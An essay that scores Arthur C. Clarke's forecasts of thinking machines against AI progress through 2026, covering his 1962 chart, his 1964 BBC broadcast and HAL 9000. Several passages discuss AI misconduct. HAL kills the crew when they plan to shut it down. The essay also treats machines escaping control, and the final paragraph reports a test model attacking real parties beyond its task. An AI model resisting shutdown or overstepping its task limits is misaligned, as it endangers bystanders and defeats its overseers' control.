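# Arthur C. Clarke's predictions of machine intelligence and how they fared

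## Clarke's case for thinking machines, from the 1940s to 1962

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was a British science fiction writer and futurist who argued for about sixty years that machines would come to think, and then to think better than people. He usually called this machine intelligence, a synonym for artificial intelligence (AI). He is best known for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film and novel, but he had made his full case six years earlier in *Profiles of the Future*, a book of essays on what technology might and might not achieve.

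Clarke's reputation as a forecaster came from his work on space. He worked on radar in the Royal Air Force during the Second World War and then took a degree in physics and mathematics, according to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*. In October 1945 the magazine *Wireless World* published his proposal for three satellites, 22,000 miles above the equator, that would relay television to the whole globe. At that height a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over one spot. Engineers had put a satellite in such an orbit by 1964.

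Clarke also dated some of his predictions. His first novel, *Prelude to Space*, written in 1947, correctly has an object hitting the Moon in 1959. It puts people in orbit in 1970 and on the Moon in 1978, both nine years late. At least in that book, he erred on the side of caution about spaceflight, the field he knew best.

### How to score him

A forecast that machines will think includes claims about what will happen, when it will happen, and how it will affect people. Each claim needs its own verdict, because a forecaster may be right that something is possible but thirty years off on the date and wrong about the consequences. Only a dated forecast, a statement that something will happen by or around a given year, can be scored for timing. It is a hit if the thing happened about when predicted, a near miss if it happened in part or some years off, and a miss otherwise.

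Clarke's fiction shows what ideas he had, but its dates do not count as forecasts, because a novelist needs a year for the plot whether or not he believes in it. Clarke nevertheless claims a "direct hit" for the 1959 date in his novel in the introduction to *Profiles of the Future* (reproduced from the last edition in Arsov 2025, *Quotes*).

The book ends with a chart of dates, although Clarke writes in the same introduction, "My only concern is with what, not with when." He also says there that the book, with a few exceptions, deals with technology and not society, but its chapter on thinking machines is largely about what will become of people.

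### Stories first

In the 1940s, Clarke wrote stories but made no dated forecast of machine intelligence. "Against the Fall of Night" appeared in *Startling Stories* in November 1948 and "The Lion of Comarre" in *Thrilling Wonder Stories* in August 1949, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke, Arthur C*. Both concern a restless young man in a far-future society that has stopped advancing. In Comarre, machines keep the inhabitants asleep and supply their dreams. The story's concern is comfort and stagnation. Capable machines are part of the setting, and Clarke makes no claim about when or how anyone would build them.

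Clarke then rewrote the earlier story as *The City and the Stars* (1956). *Arthur C. Clarke* (Westfahl, 2018) lists the novel as a revision and expansion. Clarke wanted the new version to use what he had learned about information processing. It is set a billion years from now in the city of Diaspar, which is run by a computer. The computer's memory holds nearly all the citizens as stored patterns until their turn comes to live again. An old tutor explains the idea that Clarke's later argument most depends on, which is that a pattern can be stored in ink, magnetic fields or electric charge because "all that matters is the information itself". If this is also true of people, a mind does not have to be made of flesh.

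Two years later, in October 1958, Clarke took up the subject in a non-fiction article, "Of Mind and Matter", in the magazine Fantasy & Science Fiction. The magazine's contents list gives its topic as the "ultimate impact of electronic computers". Arsov recommends reading it alongside the later chapter "The Obsolescence of Man".

### The argument of "The Obsolescence of Man"

*Playboy* first published the chapter in July 1961 as "Machina ex Deux", according to Scrapbox's *Profiles Of The Future / Arthur C. Clarke*. The book followed in 1962. Kirkus Reviews' *Profiles of the Future* called the collection "way-out entertainments". The future novelist Michael Crichton reviewed it for Harvard's student newspaper in *The Shape of the Future*, which is mostly about rockets and satellites and does not mention thinking machines.

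Clarke revised the book in 1973, 1982 and 1999. Arsov transcribes the 1999 Millennium Edition, with notes on some of the differences from the first edition. How much foresight Clarke deserves credit for depends on when he wrote each passage. The brain-sized computer in a matchbox was already in the 1962 edition, but a remark about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is plainly a late addition.

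Clarke's argument starts with prehuman apes that picked up sticks and stones. Using these tools favoured those who stood upright, had clever hands and could do without large canine teeth. Clarke therefore says it is truer that "tools invented man" than that man invented tools. The tool-using ape-men died out and were replaced by the humans their tools had produced. He sees the computer as the next such tool, but this time he expects the tool itself to replace its users.

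Clarke's prehistory is half right. Archaeologists have found stone tools in Kenya about 3.3 million years old, older than any known fossil of our own genus, which supports his claim that the first toolmakers were not human. But upright walking and smaller canines appear in fossils more than four million years old, so tools probably did not cause upright walking, though they may have driven the later growth of the brain. In any case, the story works only as an analogy. It shows that a technology can reshape its users over a very long time, but gives no reason why a technology should replace them.

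Clarke treated the brain as a physical device of about ten billion "switches", or neurons, in enormously complex circuits. A famous neurophysiologist of the 1950s had said that an electronic copy would fill the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. Clarke replied that this estimate assumed vacuum tubes and that the transistor had already made it obsolete. In the first edition he said the machine would fit on one floor of the building. By 1999 he said it would fit inside a human skull, and added a note in brackets to read "matchbox" instead.

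Clarke's count was too low. In 2009 a team that included the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that the brain has about 86 billion neurons. Calling them switches was a bigger error, because each neuron receives signals through thousands of connections of differing strength, and those strengths hold much of what a person has learned. The whole brain has something like a hundred trillion of these connections. To imitate a single cortical neuron in software, researchers in 2021 needed an artificial neural network five to eight layers deep. Clarke's premise that the brain is a physical device still stands, but he should have counted connections rather than neurons.

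Clarke next relied on a calculation by John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first modern computers. Clarke reports that von Neumann found electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones. They were already a million times faster, and since a designer can trade speed for size, a computer as powerful as a brain "need be no bigger than a matchbox".

The first number looks like a comparison with the least energy that physics requires to erase one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If a brain has ten billion neurons, as Clarke assumed, and each fires ten times a second on a total supply of 20 watts, each firing uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, about seventy billion times the minimum. But each firing also crosses thousands of connections, so a fairer figure per connection is nearer ten million times the minimum. That still leaves vast room for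 improvement, and real chips have used up only some of it.

Clarke was far closer than the neurophysiologist on size and speed. *Computers*, a popular book from 1962, reported that a computer could perform three million operations in the time it took to read a sentence. Nvidia's H100 processor, released in 2022, performs about a thousand trillion operations every second on a piece of silicon of about eight square centimetres, which holds 80 billion transistors. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that this speed is more likely than not enough to match a human brain. The silicon would fit easily in Clarke's matchbox, but its memory, power supply and cooling would not. The processor also draws up to 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20.

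Clarke criticised the human body more than his argument required. He argued that the eye is a poor camera, sharp only at the centre of its view, and that the body must rebuild itself "molecule by molecule, every few weeks". The second claim is an exaggeration, since most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime. He conceded that living things repair and reproduce themselves, but said this advantage would be "short-lived" because the principles of self-reproducing machines were already known. More than sixty years later, no machine builds a copy of itself from raw materials without people, and making a modern chip depends on thousands of suppliers.

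Clarke also called the challenge of space the greatest single stimulus to mechanical intelligence. He was right that machines would explore the planets while people stayed near home, but machine intelligence developed in data centres on Earth. The rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021, runs on a radiation-hardened version of a processor from the 1990s.

### What the hardware leaves out

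If all of the above is true, a machine could be as intelligent as a person. But a machine with a hundred trillion adjustable connections would not be a mind without the right settings, and Clarke's premises about size, speed and materials don't specify what those are. Carlsmith attached the same condition to his own estimate, saying that the hardware would be enough given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

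Clarke thought machine intelligence would take more than raw speed. In the chapter, he mentions laboratory machines that learned from their mistakes and expects a second generation of computers designed by other computers. Times Higher Education's *Space-age Odysseus* notes that he also comments on the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who had proposed in 1950 that engineers build a simple machine and teach it as one teaches a child. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated the perceptron, a small network that learned to sort patterns from examples. Learning was the other half of the answer, and the idea was already in circulation, but Clarke treated it as a supporting detail and based his calculations on hardware.

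The method that eventually worked descends from Rosenblatt's. An artificial neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The weights start out random. Engineers give the network an example, measure how wrong its answer is, and calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error. After a huge number of corrections, the network can do things nobody has written rules for. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion words and pieces of words, most of them written by people on the internet.

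The history of this training procedure partly supports Clarke's argument and partly weakens it. Researchers had the procedure by the 1980s, but it produced large gains only after 2010, when fast graphics chips made large networks practical. Anyone who had bet on hardware in 1962 would have done better than most of those who spent the following decades writing rules of reasoning by hand. But Clarke's argument leaves out the role of data. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, and GPT-3 needed about three thousand times as much language to learn what it did, so equal hardware evidently does not mean equal learning. Machines with fast chips became able to hold a conversation by training on the writing of humans, the species Clarke expected them to replace.

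### Beyond the designers, and beyond control

Clarke called it "wholly fallacious" to think that a computer can never be cleverer than its makers because it does only what they tell it to do, a thought many people in 1962 found comforting. He cited Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), whose thesis was that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

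Clarke took the words from a 1960 article by Wiener, who had in mind a draughts program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program improved by playing, and after some hours of practice it could beat Samuel. That one counterexample disproves the general claim that no machine can outdo its maker, and much stronger ones have followed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and became stronger than any human player after hours of playing against itself. The premise that machines can outdo their makers has held up best, because machines can learn.

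Wiener's second point was that even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may need far longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it, in which case their criticism comes too late to matter. Clarke concluded that machines less intelligent than people "might escape from our control by sheer speed of operation". Scrapbox quotes the sentence with "men" where the 1999 text has "us", which suggests an older version of the sentence.

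Something close to this experiment has since happened in stock markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by almost a thousand points, most of it within minutes, before prices recovered. The programs involved were not intelligent in any interesting sense. American regulators published their explanation nearly five months later. They also extended the automatic halts that stop trading in a share when its price moves too fast, so people need not lose control of a fast system if they have built in a way to stop it. Wiener may have been too hopeful in supposing that people would sooner or later understand the elements of any machine they could make. Engineers who train large neural networks still cannot explain much of what goes on inside them.

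### Partners, then successors

Clarke expected a "brief Golden Age" first, in which people would enjoy the powers of their new machine partners and some would join with them. He traced the idea of joining with machines to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who proposed in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) that people would replace the body with machinery part by part until only the brain was left. In the first edition of his book, Clarke wondered what Bernal, by then sixty and a Fellow of the Royal Society, thought of his "youthful indiscretion".

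Clarke's own version was less surgical. He suggested that people might enter "temporary unions" with machines, becoming a spaceship or a submarine rather than just steering it. The wording is older than any of the revised editions, since the media theorist Marshall McLuhan quoted the passage in a newspaper review of December 1965, which appears in Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*.

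Around a million people have received cochlear implants, which feed sound directly to the auditory nerve, and experimental brain implants have let a few paralysed patients move a cursor or produce speech. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury. None has let a person inhabit a machine, such as a submarine, as if it were their own body. People instead work with computers through keyboards, screens and ordinary language, without surgery.

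Clarke thought the partnership between human and machine would not last, because the organic half would become a hindrance and the machine would have to discard it. Chess offers a small test of this prediction. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. That advantage shrank as the programs improved, and by most accounts it was gone within about two decades. Clarke's sequence, in which the human goes from partner to passenger to hindrance, looks about right for a closed game with a clear winner.

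Getting from there to the end of humanity takes another premise, which the example of the ape-men doesn't provide. They lost out to their own descendants in competition for the same food and ground. Being outclassed at a task doesn't necessarily mean losing one's place in the world. More people play chess now than before machines won at it. Whether people lose their place depends on who controls the machines and what the machines are built to pursue. Clarke mostly passed over these matters, assuring readers that intelligent machines would be cooperative. He also gave no date for the end of humanity. The closest the 1999 text comes is a remark that machines may surpass people "in the very near future", which is too vague to score.

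The prospect did not trouble Clarke. He wrote that no individual lives for ever, and he saw no reason why the species should. He borrowed Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and thought that serving as this link was a sufficient purpose for humanity.

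## The 1962 chart and the 1964 BBC broadcast, scored

Clarke gave few dates in his chapter on thinking machines, but he supplied them in the chart at the end of the book. His *Time chart full* (1962), a scan in the University of Liverpool's archive, lists past achievements followed by forecasts, decade by decade, to 2100. The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere* lists the fields of these forecasts as transport, communication, materials, biology, chemistry and physics.

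Five entries directly concern machine intelligence: translating machines, artificial intelligence, robots, machine intelligence that exceeds ours, and a "world brain". Readers' copies of the chart differ on some of the years. The fullest list comes from tinerj, a member of an American pilots' forum. SwayBlog's *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C Clarke review* is a repost of a British review of the 1999 edition.

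| Entry | tinerj | The Engineer | SwayBlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating machines | 1970 | – | 1970 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2000 | late 1990s | – |
| Global library | 2010 | 2005 | 2000 |
| Robots | 2020 | – | – |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 | – | – |
| World brain | 2100 | – | – |

Three readers of the chart give three different dates for the global library, five years apart. An entry printed between two decade marks would explain the spread, and a change between editions might too. Either way, dates read from the chart are reliable to within about a decade.

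### Do the dates count?

In the introduction where Clarke said he was not concerned with dates, he also wrote that anything achievable would probably come within a hundred years. Someone with that view would treat the chart mainly as a ranking from easiest to hardest, so the order of the entries is better evidence of his judgement than the years are.

But he did print years, and people took them as forecasts. The cover of the 1964 Bantam paperback advertised "how we will actually live in the year 2100", with machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human beings. Time's *Science Fiction*, a profile of Clarke from the late 1960s, repeated his dates for alien contact (2030), artificial life (2060) and immortality (2090) as signs of growing confidence in his gift for prophecy. Clarke also kept the chart in the 1999 edition, when its entries for 1970 were almost thirty years overdue.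 He claimed credit in the same book for his lucky 1959 Moon date, so it seems fair to score his other dates too, with a decade's tolerance.

### Translating machines (1970)

This was a conventional forecast in 1962. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University had shown reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. The organisers spoke of practical systems within three to five years, and American government agencies funded a decade of research.

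The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first researchers in machine translation, had already explained in 1960 why it would be harder than that. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen." A person takes the pen to be a child's playpen because they know that boxes are usually bigger than writing pens, but no dictionary or grammar contains that fact. Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine would need something like an encyclopaedia's worth of general knowledge to translate reliably, and he thought supplying it was hopeless.

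In 1966, four years before Clarke's date for machine translation, ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, reached a similar verdict on practical grounds. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, a pioneer of the communications satellites that Clarke had proposed. The committee found machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive, and saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. American funding then fell sharply.

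Computers had translated sentences before Clarke drew his chart, so his 1970 entry for a translating machine is a forecast only if it means something better, such as a translation people could trust without a human correcting it. There is still a case for giving him the point, because in 1970 the US Air Force began using a program called Systran to turn Russian technical papers into rough English.

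That took decades more. Around 1990, IBM researchers stopped writing grammar rules and had a computer use the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which words tended to correspond. In 2006, Google offered free translation based on similar statistics. In 2016 it switched to a neural network, which cut errors by an average of about 60 per cent on several major language pairs in Google's own tests. Current language models handle Bar-Hillel's pen example easily, using knowledge learned from huge amounts of text, a source he had not considered. The entry missed by about forty years, and SwayBlog also marks it wrong.

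Clarke also got the order wrong. He put translation thirty years before artificial intelligence, as if it were a simpler first step, but it turned out to need much of the same technology. When Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation.

### Artificial intelligence (about 2000)

The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal, and the readers' lists have it on Clarke's chart. Open Culture's *Sci-Fi Writer Arthur C. Clarke Predicts the Future in 1964* wrongly states that nobody used the phrase at the time. It is less clear what Clarke meant by it.

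A weak reading of the entry, which requires only a machine that does one thing for which people need intelligence, makes the forecast too easy. On that reading, Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov would be a hit, within three years of the date. But Arthur Samuel's draughts program was already beating him before the chart existed, so Clarke would have been predicting something that had already happened.

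The strong reading requires a machine with general ability, one that can usually give a sensible answer to an unfamiliar question on any subject, asked in ordinary language. No machine in 2000 came close. The public first got such a machine in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, though that early version made elementary mistakes.

Clarke's remarks favour the strong reading. In NOVA's *Sir Arthur C. Clarke's Vision of the Computer-Dominated Future*, from an American television series that began in 1974, he said that artificial intelligence "doesn't really exist yet at any level", because the most complex computers were still "high-speed morons". Programs had been playing respectable chess for years by then, and he evidently didn't count them. In the 1999 edition, as Arsov transcribes it, Clarke applied "high-speed morons" to most of "today's computers", although he added that people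 already regarded Deep Blue's win as a turning point in history. By his own standard, the entry missed by a little over twenty years.

### Robots (2020)

General Motors had put an industrial robot to work in 1961, so this entry too has to be read as predicting more than its literal wording. By 2020 factories around the world were running about three million robots, nearly all of them fixed in place and repeating set movements. That October, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. No robot on sale anywhere could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. The prediction was a near miss, because machines could do particular jobs well but none was a general-purpose servant.

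Clarke correctly put robots after artificial intelligence, by twenty years, whereas most science fiction had the two arriving together. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult and very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Programs now write essays and prove theorems, while getting robots to fold laundry is still a research problem. Clarke gave no reason for this order in the lists, so it may have been luck.

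### Machine intelligence exceeds ours (2080)

Clarke's most consequential entry is not due until 2080, but evidence from 2026 already bears on it. The best of that evidence comes from mathematics.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had thought the number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that nine outside mathematicians had checked the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed by another such system, is false in three or more dimensions. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers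 and had been open since 1859, was proved in November, also with AI.

The Jacobian case counts against the view that computers are just fast morons. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A search like Deep Blue's would probably not have found it.

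*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a test in which the company's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests as they went. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. This is a large lead in diagnosis, which is one part of a doctor's work. The simulations did not require anyone to examine a patient or notice what the notes left out.

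The results are weaker when the work is varied and a customer has to accept it. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as the paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, the best published result. That agent still fell short of the professional on almost six projects in ten, and the index excludes manual work.

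The entry on machine intelligence exceeding ours has therefore come true more than fifty years early if a machine only has to beat nearly everyone at some of the hardest intellectual work, but it has not come true yet if the machine must do about everything a capable person can do with the mind. The second reading is the more natural meaning of Clarke's words, and the one advertised on the Bantam cover.

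Even on that reading, 2080 now looks too late. For it to be about right, progress would have to slow almost to a stop soon and stay slow for decades. That could happen, since the projects that agents still fail may be much harder than the ones they have mastered. But even before the results above, experts had come to expect a date much earlier than Clarke's. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Clarke also gave up on 2080. A 2001 list that Kurzweil reproduces in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future* puts human-level AI in 2020.

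Clarke allowed eighty years between artificial intelligence and this entry, a machine intelligence greater than ours. That is odd, because his own chapter gives reasons to expect a short gap: it describes computers designing better computers and running far faster than brains. If ChatGPT counts as the first general artificial intelligence, however crude, machines went from there to the Riemann hypothesis in four years. Clarke expected artificial intelligence too early and, very probably, a machine intelligence greater than ours too late.

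### The world brain (2100)

H. G. Wells had used the phrase "world brain" in the 1930s for a permanent encyclopaedia, constantly revised and open to everyone. Clarke lists a global library separately, and that prediction came true by any of the three dates readers give for it. By 2000 Google's index covered a billion web pages, and by 2010 Google had scanned millions of books. A world brain should therefore be something more, perhaps a system that thinks with the library's contents. The phrase reminded tinerj of the internet, and a present-day reader might think of a language model that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people. The chart gives only the two words, which is too little to choose between these interpretations, and the prediction's date is still 74 years away.

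### The *Horizon* broadcast

Two years after *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke repeated the forecast on television in looser terms. "The Knowledge Explosion" aired on 21 September 1964 as the sixth episode of the BBC's new science series *Horizon*, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicted The Future From 1964, And Did Pretty Well*. Open Culture's *In 1964, Arthur C. Clarke Predicts the Internet, 3D Printers* (2014) describes the opening, in which a narrator tours a model future city in the General Motors pavilion at the New York World's Fair. Clarke then speaks to the camera and tells viewers that if he sounds reasonable he will have failed, a test he took from the book's introduction.

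In a passage that Fortune (2024) quotes, Clarke said the most intelligent inhabitants of the future would be machines. The electronic brains of 1964 were "complete morons", but in "another generation" this would no longer be true. They would start to think and eventually "completely out-think their makers". As in the book, he did not mind. He said modern humans had replaced the Neanderthals, and people should feel privileged to be a stepping stone to something higher. He thought biological evolution was about finished and mechanical evolution would go thousands of times faster.

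Only the first step has even an approximate date. A generation is 25 to 30 years, which puts it between 1989 and 1994, slightly earlier than the chart does. Those were poor years for the field. The market for specialised AI computers had collapsed in 1987, and companies were finding that their expert systems, programs built from hundreds of hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain and failed on any case the rules did not cover. Kasparov beat Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, in both games of a short match in 1989. There were some successes, including a neural network at Bell Laboratories that read handwritten postcode digits, but "moron" was still a fair description of a machine that could do nothing else. Clarke's date was wrong. ChatGPT appeared 58 years after the broadcast, about twice as long as he had predicted.

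Clarke said only "eventually," so his timing cannot be scored. The prediction itself is holding up well, since the mathematicians and engineers who built the systems of 2026 could not have produced those proofs themselves.

In the 1964 broadcast, Clarke predicted intelligent animal servants as well as intelligent machines. He expected people to breed or train them from other species, above all the great apes, dolphins and whales, though he joked that the apes would soon form a trade union. Nobody has done this or seriously tried. The idea was more than a joke to him, because in his 1962 chart he also predicted that people would understand the languages of whales and dolphins by 1970.

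His other large miss in the broadcast was the prediction that the city would lose its purpose and might hardly exist by 2000. He inferred this from a good forecast, that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth and do their jobs from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* quotes him as expecting this "possibly 50 years from now". By 2014, laptops and video calls had made it practical for a good deal of office work. But the urban share of the world's population rose from about a third in 1964 to more than half by 2007, and most large cities kept most of their people when the pandemic of 2020 sent millions of office workers home. Clarke had assumed that people put up with cities for the sake of office jobs, and had overlooked that they also live there to be near other people.

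## HAL 9000 and the dates Clarke gave later, 1968 to 2008

In the year of the *Horizon* broadcast, Clarke began work with the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The film and Clarke's novel came out in 1968. HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Jupiter in the film and Saturn in the novel. HAL keeps three hibernating crew members alive, and talks and plays chess with the other two. HAL then predicts that part of the antenna will fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with the part. When they discuss shutting HAL down, it kills four of the five crew members. The survivor, David Bowman, disconnects it.

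HAL gives its birthday as 12 January 1992 in the film and 12 January 1997 in the novel. A date in a story isn't normally a forecast, but Clarke later wrote that when he and Kubrick were working on the script, "even 1992 seemed a reasonable date." The remark is in the 1999 postscript to his chapter on thinking machines, which Arsov transcribes. HAL can therefore be scored as a forecast of a machine about as intelligent as a person within 25 to 30 years, which is close to the "another generation" of the broadcast.

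### Minsky, Good and the grown brain

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, advised Kubrick and visited the set. The computer scientist David Stork, who has written at length about HAL, credits Minsky with more influence on the film's vision of computing than anyone except Kubrick and Clarke. In his filmed recollections on Web of Stories, however, Minsky says that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL beyond the fact that the film had an intelligent machine in it. He also recalls, in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*, doubting that the computers would understand what they were saying very well, which made him more cautious than the film about language, the ability HAL depends on most.

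The other adviser was I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war. In a 1965 article, Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

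In the novel, Minsky and Good showed in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically, so that engineers could grow a brain by a process "strikingly analogous to the development of a human brain". Nobody would ever know the exact details of such a brain, and they would be far too complicated to understand anyway.

This is Clarke's best guess about how thinking machines would work. His 1962 calculation covered size and speed but not how a machine would get its abilities. Here he says it would learn them, and that its makers would not be able to understand how it worked. He had the right decade, since the training procedure behind today's networks became widely known in 1986. But he was wrong to credit Minsky, who in 1969 published *Perceptrons* with Seymour Papert, a mathematical study of what simple networks could not do, which helped turn researchers away from networks for more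 than a decade.

### HAL's abilities against real computers

Stork edited the first careful assessment of HAL, *HAL's Legacy* (1997), which came out in time for HAL's birthday in the novel. Specialists each wrote about one part of HAL, such as its chess or its speech, and Clarke wrote the foreword (Publishers Weekly, *Dave My Mind Is Going*, 1996). The opening chapter ruled out any chance of a real HAL by 2001. In *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (2001), Stork judged that real technology had surpassed the film's in chess, computer hardware and graphics but had fallen far short in speech, language, vision, lip-reading, planning and common sense.

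Clarke's prediction about chess clearly came true. In the novel, HAL can beat anyone, but its programmers have set it to win only half its games to keep up the crew's morale. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, four months after HAL became operational in the novel. By 2001 a good program on a home computer played at grandmaster strength, and now a free one on a phone can beat the world champion.

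HAL's conversation took much longer. Producing speech was easier. In the early 1960s Clarke had heard a computer at Bell Laboratories sing "Daisy Bell", the song HAL sings as Bowman disconnects it. In 2001, dictation programs could transcribe continuous speech from a user whose voice they had been trained on, and telephone systems could answer questions about flight times, but none of them could follow a conversation. Since 2024 people have been able to talk aloud with a chatbot that usually answers in under half a second. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's test, in which judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program and had to say which was which. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. In Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), Clarke had in mind a harder test, with hours of talk ranging over "the whole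 arena of human affairs". Even so, talking computers have now become about as fluent as HAL, roughly thirty years after its birthday.

In the film, the astronauts shut themselves in a small pod to talk privately, and HAL reads their lips through the window. Clarke admitted in the 1999 postscript that he had thought this "somewhat improbable", and noted that lip-reading was now a subject of intensive research. In 2001, research systems worked only with small vocabularies or as an aid to listening in noise. Researchers at Oxford and DeepMind reported in 2016 that their network got nearly half the words right in silent clips of BBC television, while a professional lip-reader got about one in eight. By 2023, the best systems got about four words in five right on recorded talks. HAL's task is still harder than these published tests, because most of the speakers in the talks faced the camera, whereas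 HAL sees two men in profile.

Planning software was further along in 2001 than Stork's list suggests, at least in space. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of several days. Engineers gave it goals, and it worked out its own schedule of actions. When they simulated equipment failures, it worked around them, though it also froze once because of a programming error. Remote Agent could plan only for the one spacecraft its designers had described to it in detail. Agents built on language models now plan and carry out hours of computer work in settings nobody has described to them.

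Nobody has yet put such a machine in charge of a spacecraft with people aboard. SpaceX's Dragon capsule has docked itself with the International Space Station since 2019, but it uses conventional software, and controllers on the ground monitor it. Nobody can put astronauts into hibernation either, so there is no hibernating crew for a computer to look after, as HAL did.

The film was also wrong about the size of computers. HAL is as big as a school bus, and Stork points out that the film shows no laptops. Clarke's own 1962 prediction of a computer in a matchbox was closer. According to Wurth's *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, Stork told the local newspaper in HAL's fictional birthplace that the film-makers "were optimistic, or the field was much harder" than it had looked. Either way, the date was about thirty years too early for most of HAL's abilities, though nearly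 all of them were achievable.

### Does intelligence bring cooperation?

HAL's murders are awkward for Clarke, because he had written in *Profiles of the Future* that the idea of hostile intelligent machines was too absurd to be worth refuting. He said that people who feared them were projecting their own aggressive instincts, "inherited from the jungle", and that "the higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness."

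The first half of this is reasonable, since evolution gave people their aggression and a machine with a different history need not have any. But a machine can do harm without hostility if people stand in the way of its goal. Good had seen this difficulty in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Clarke quoted the sentence in his *Playboy* essay but omitted the condition.

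In the essay, Clarke promises that the societies of people and machines will have "no areas of conflict". He also jokes that the machines might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150 if they thought a million people too many. Fehlinger (2001), in *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*, recalls the joke from about 1968 and reports finding it again in Clarke's collected essays, so Clarke had let it stand. Good had opened his 1965 article by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but by 1998 he thought the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", according to the writer James Barrat.

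Clarke explained the murders most fully in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's designers had built it to process information without distortion or concealment. Officials then ordered it to hide the real purpose of the mission from Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole. HAL could not follow both its design and the order while it had to talk to them. It could complete the mission alone, and with the crew dead it would have nobody to deceive.

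This puts the blame on the officials, which fits Clarke's remark in the 1962 chapter that it is easy to guess who would start a war between men and machines. The final chapter of *HAL's Legacy* is about that question of blame, as Internet Infidels' *Hal's Legacy* notes. But the explanation fails as a defence of the rule. As a novelist, Clarke had found the flaw in what he said as an essayist, since HAL is highly intelligent and has no malice, yet kills four people because its orders conflict.

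Something like this fictional case happened in July 2026, during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

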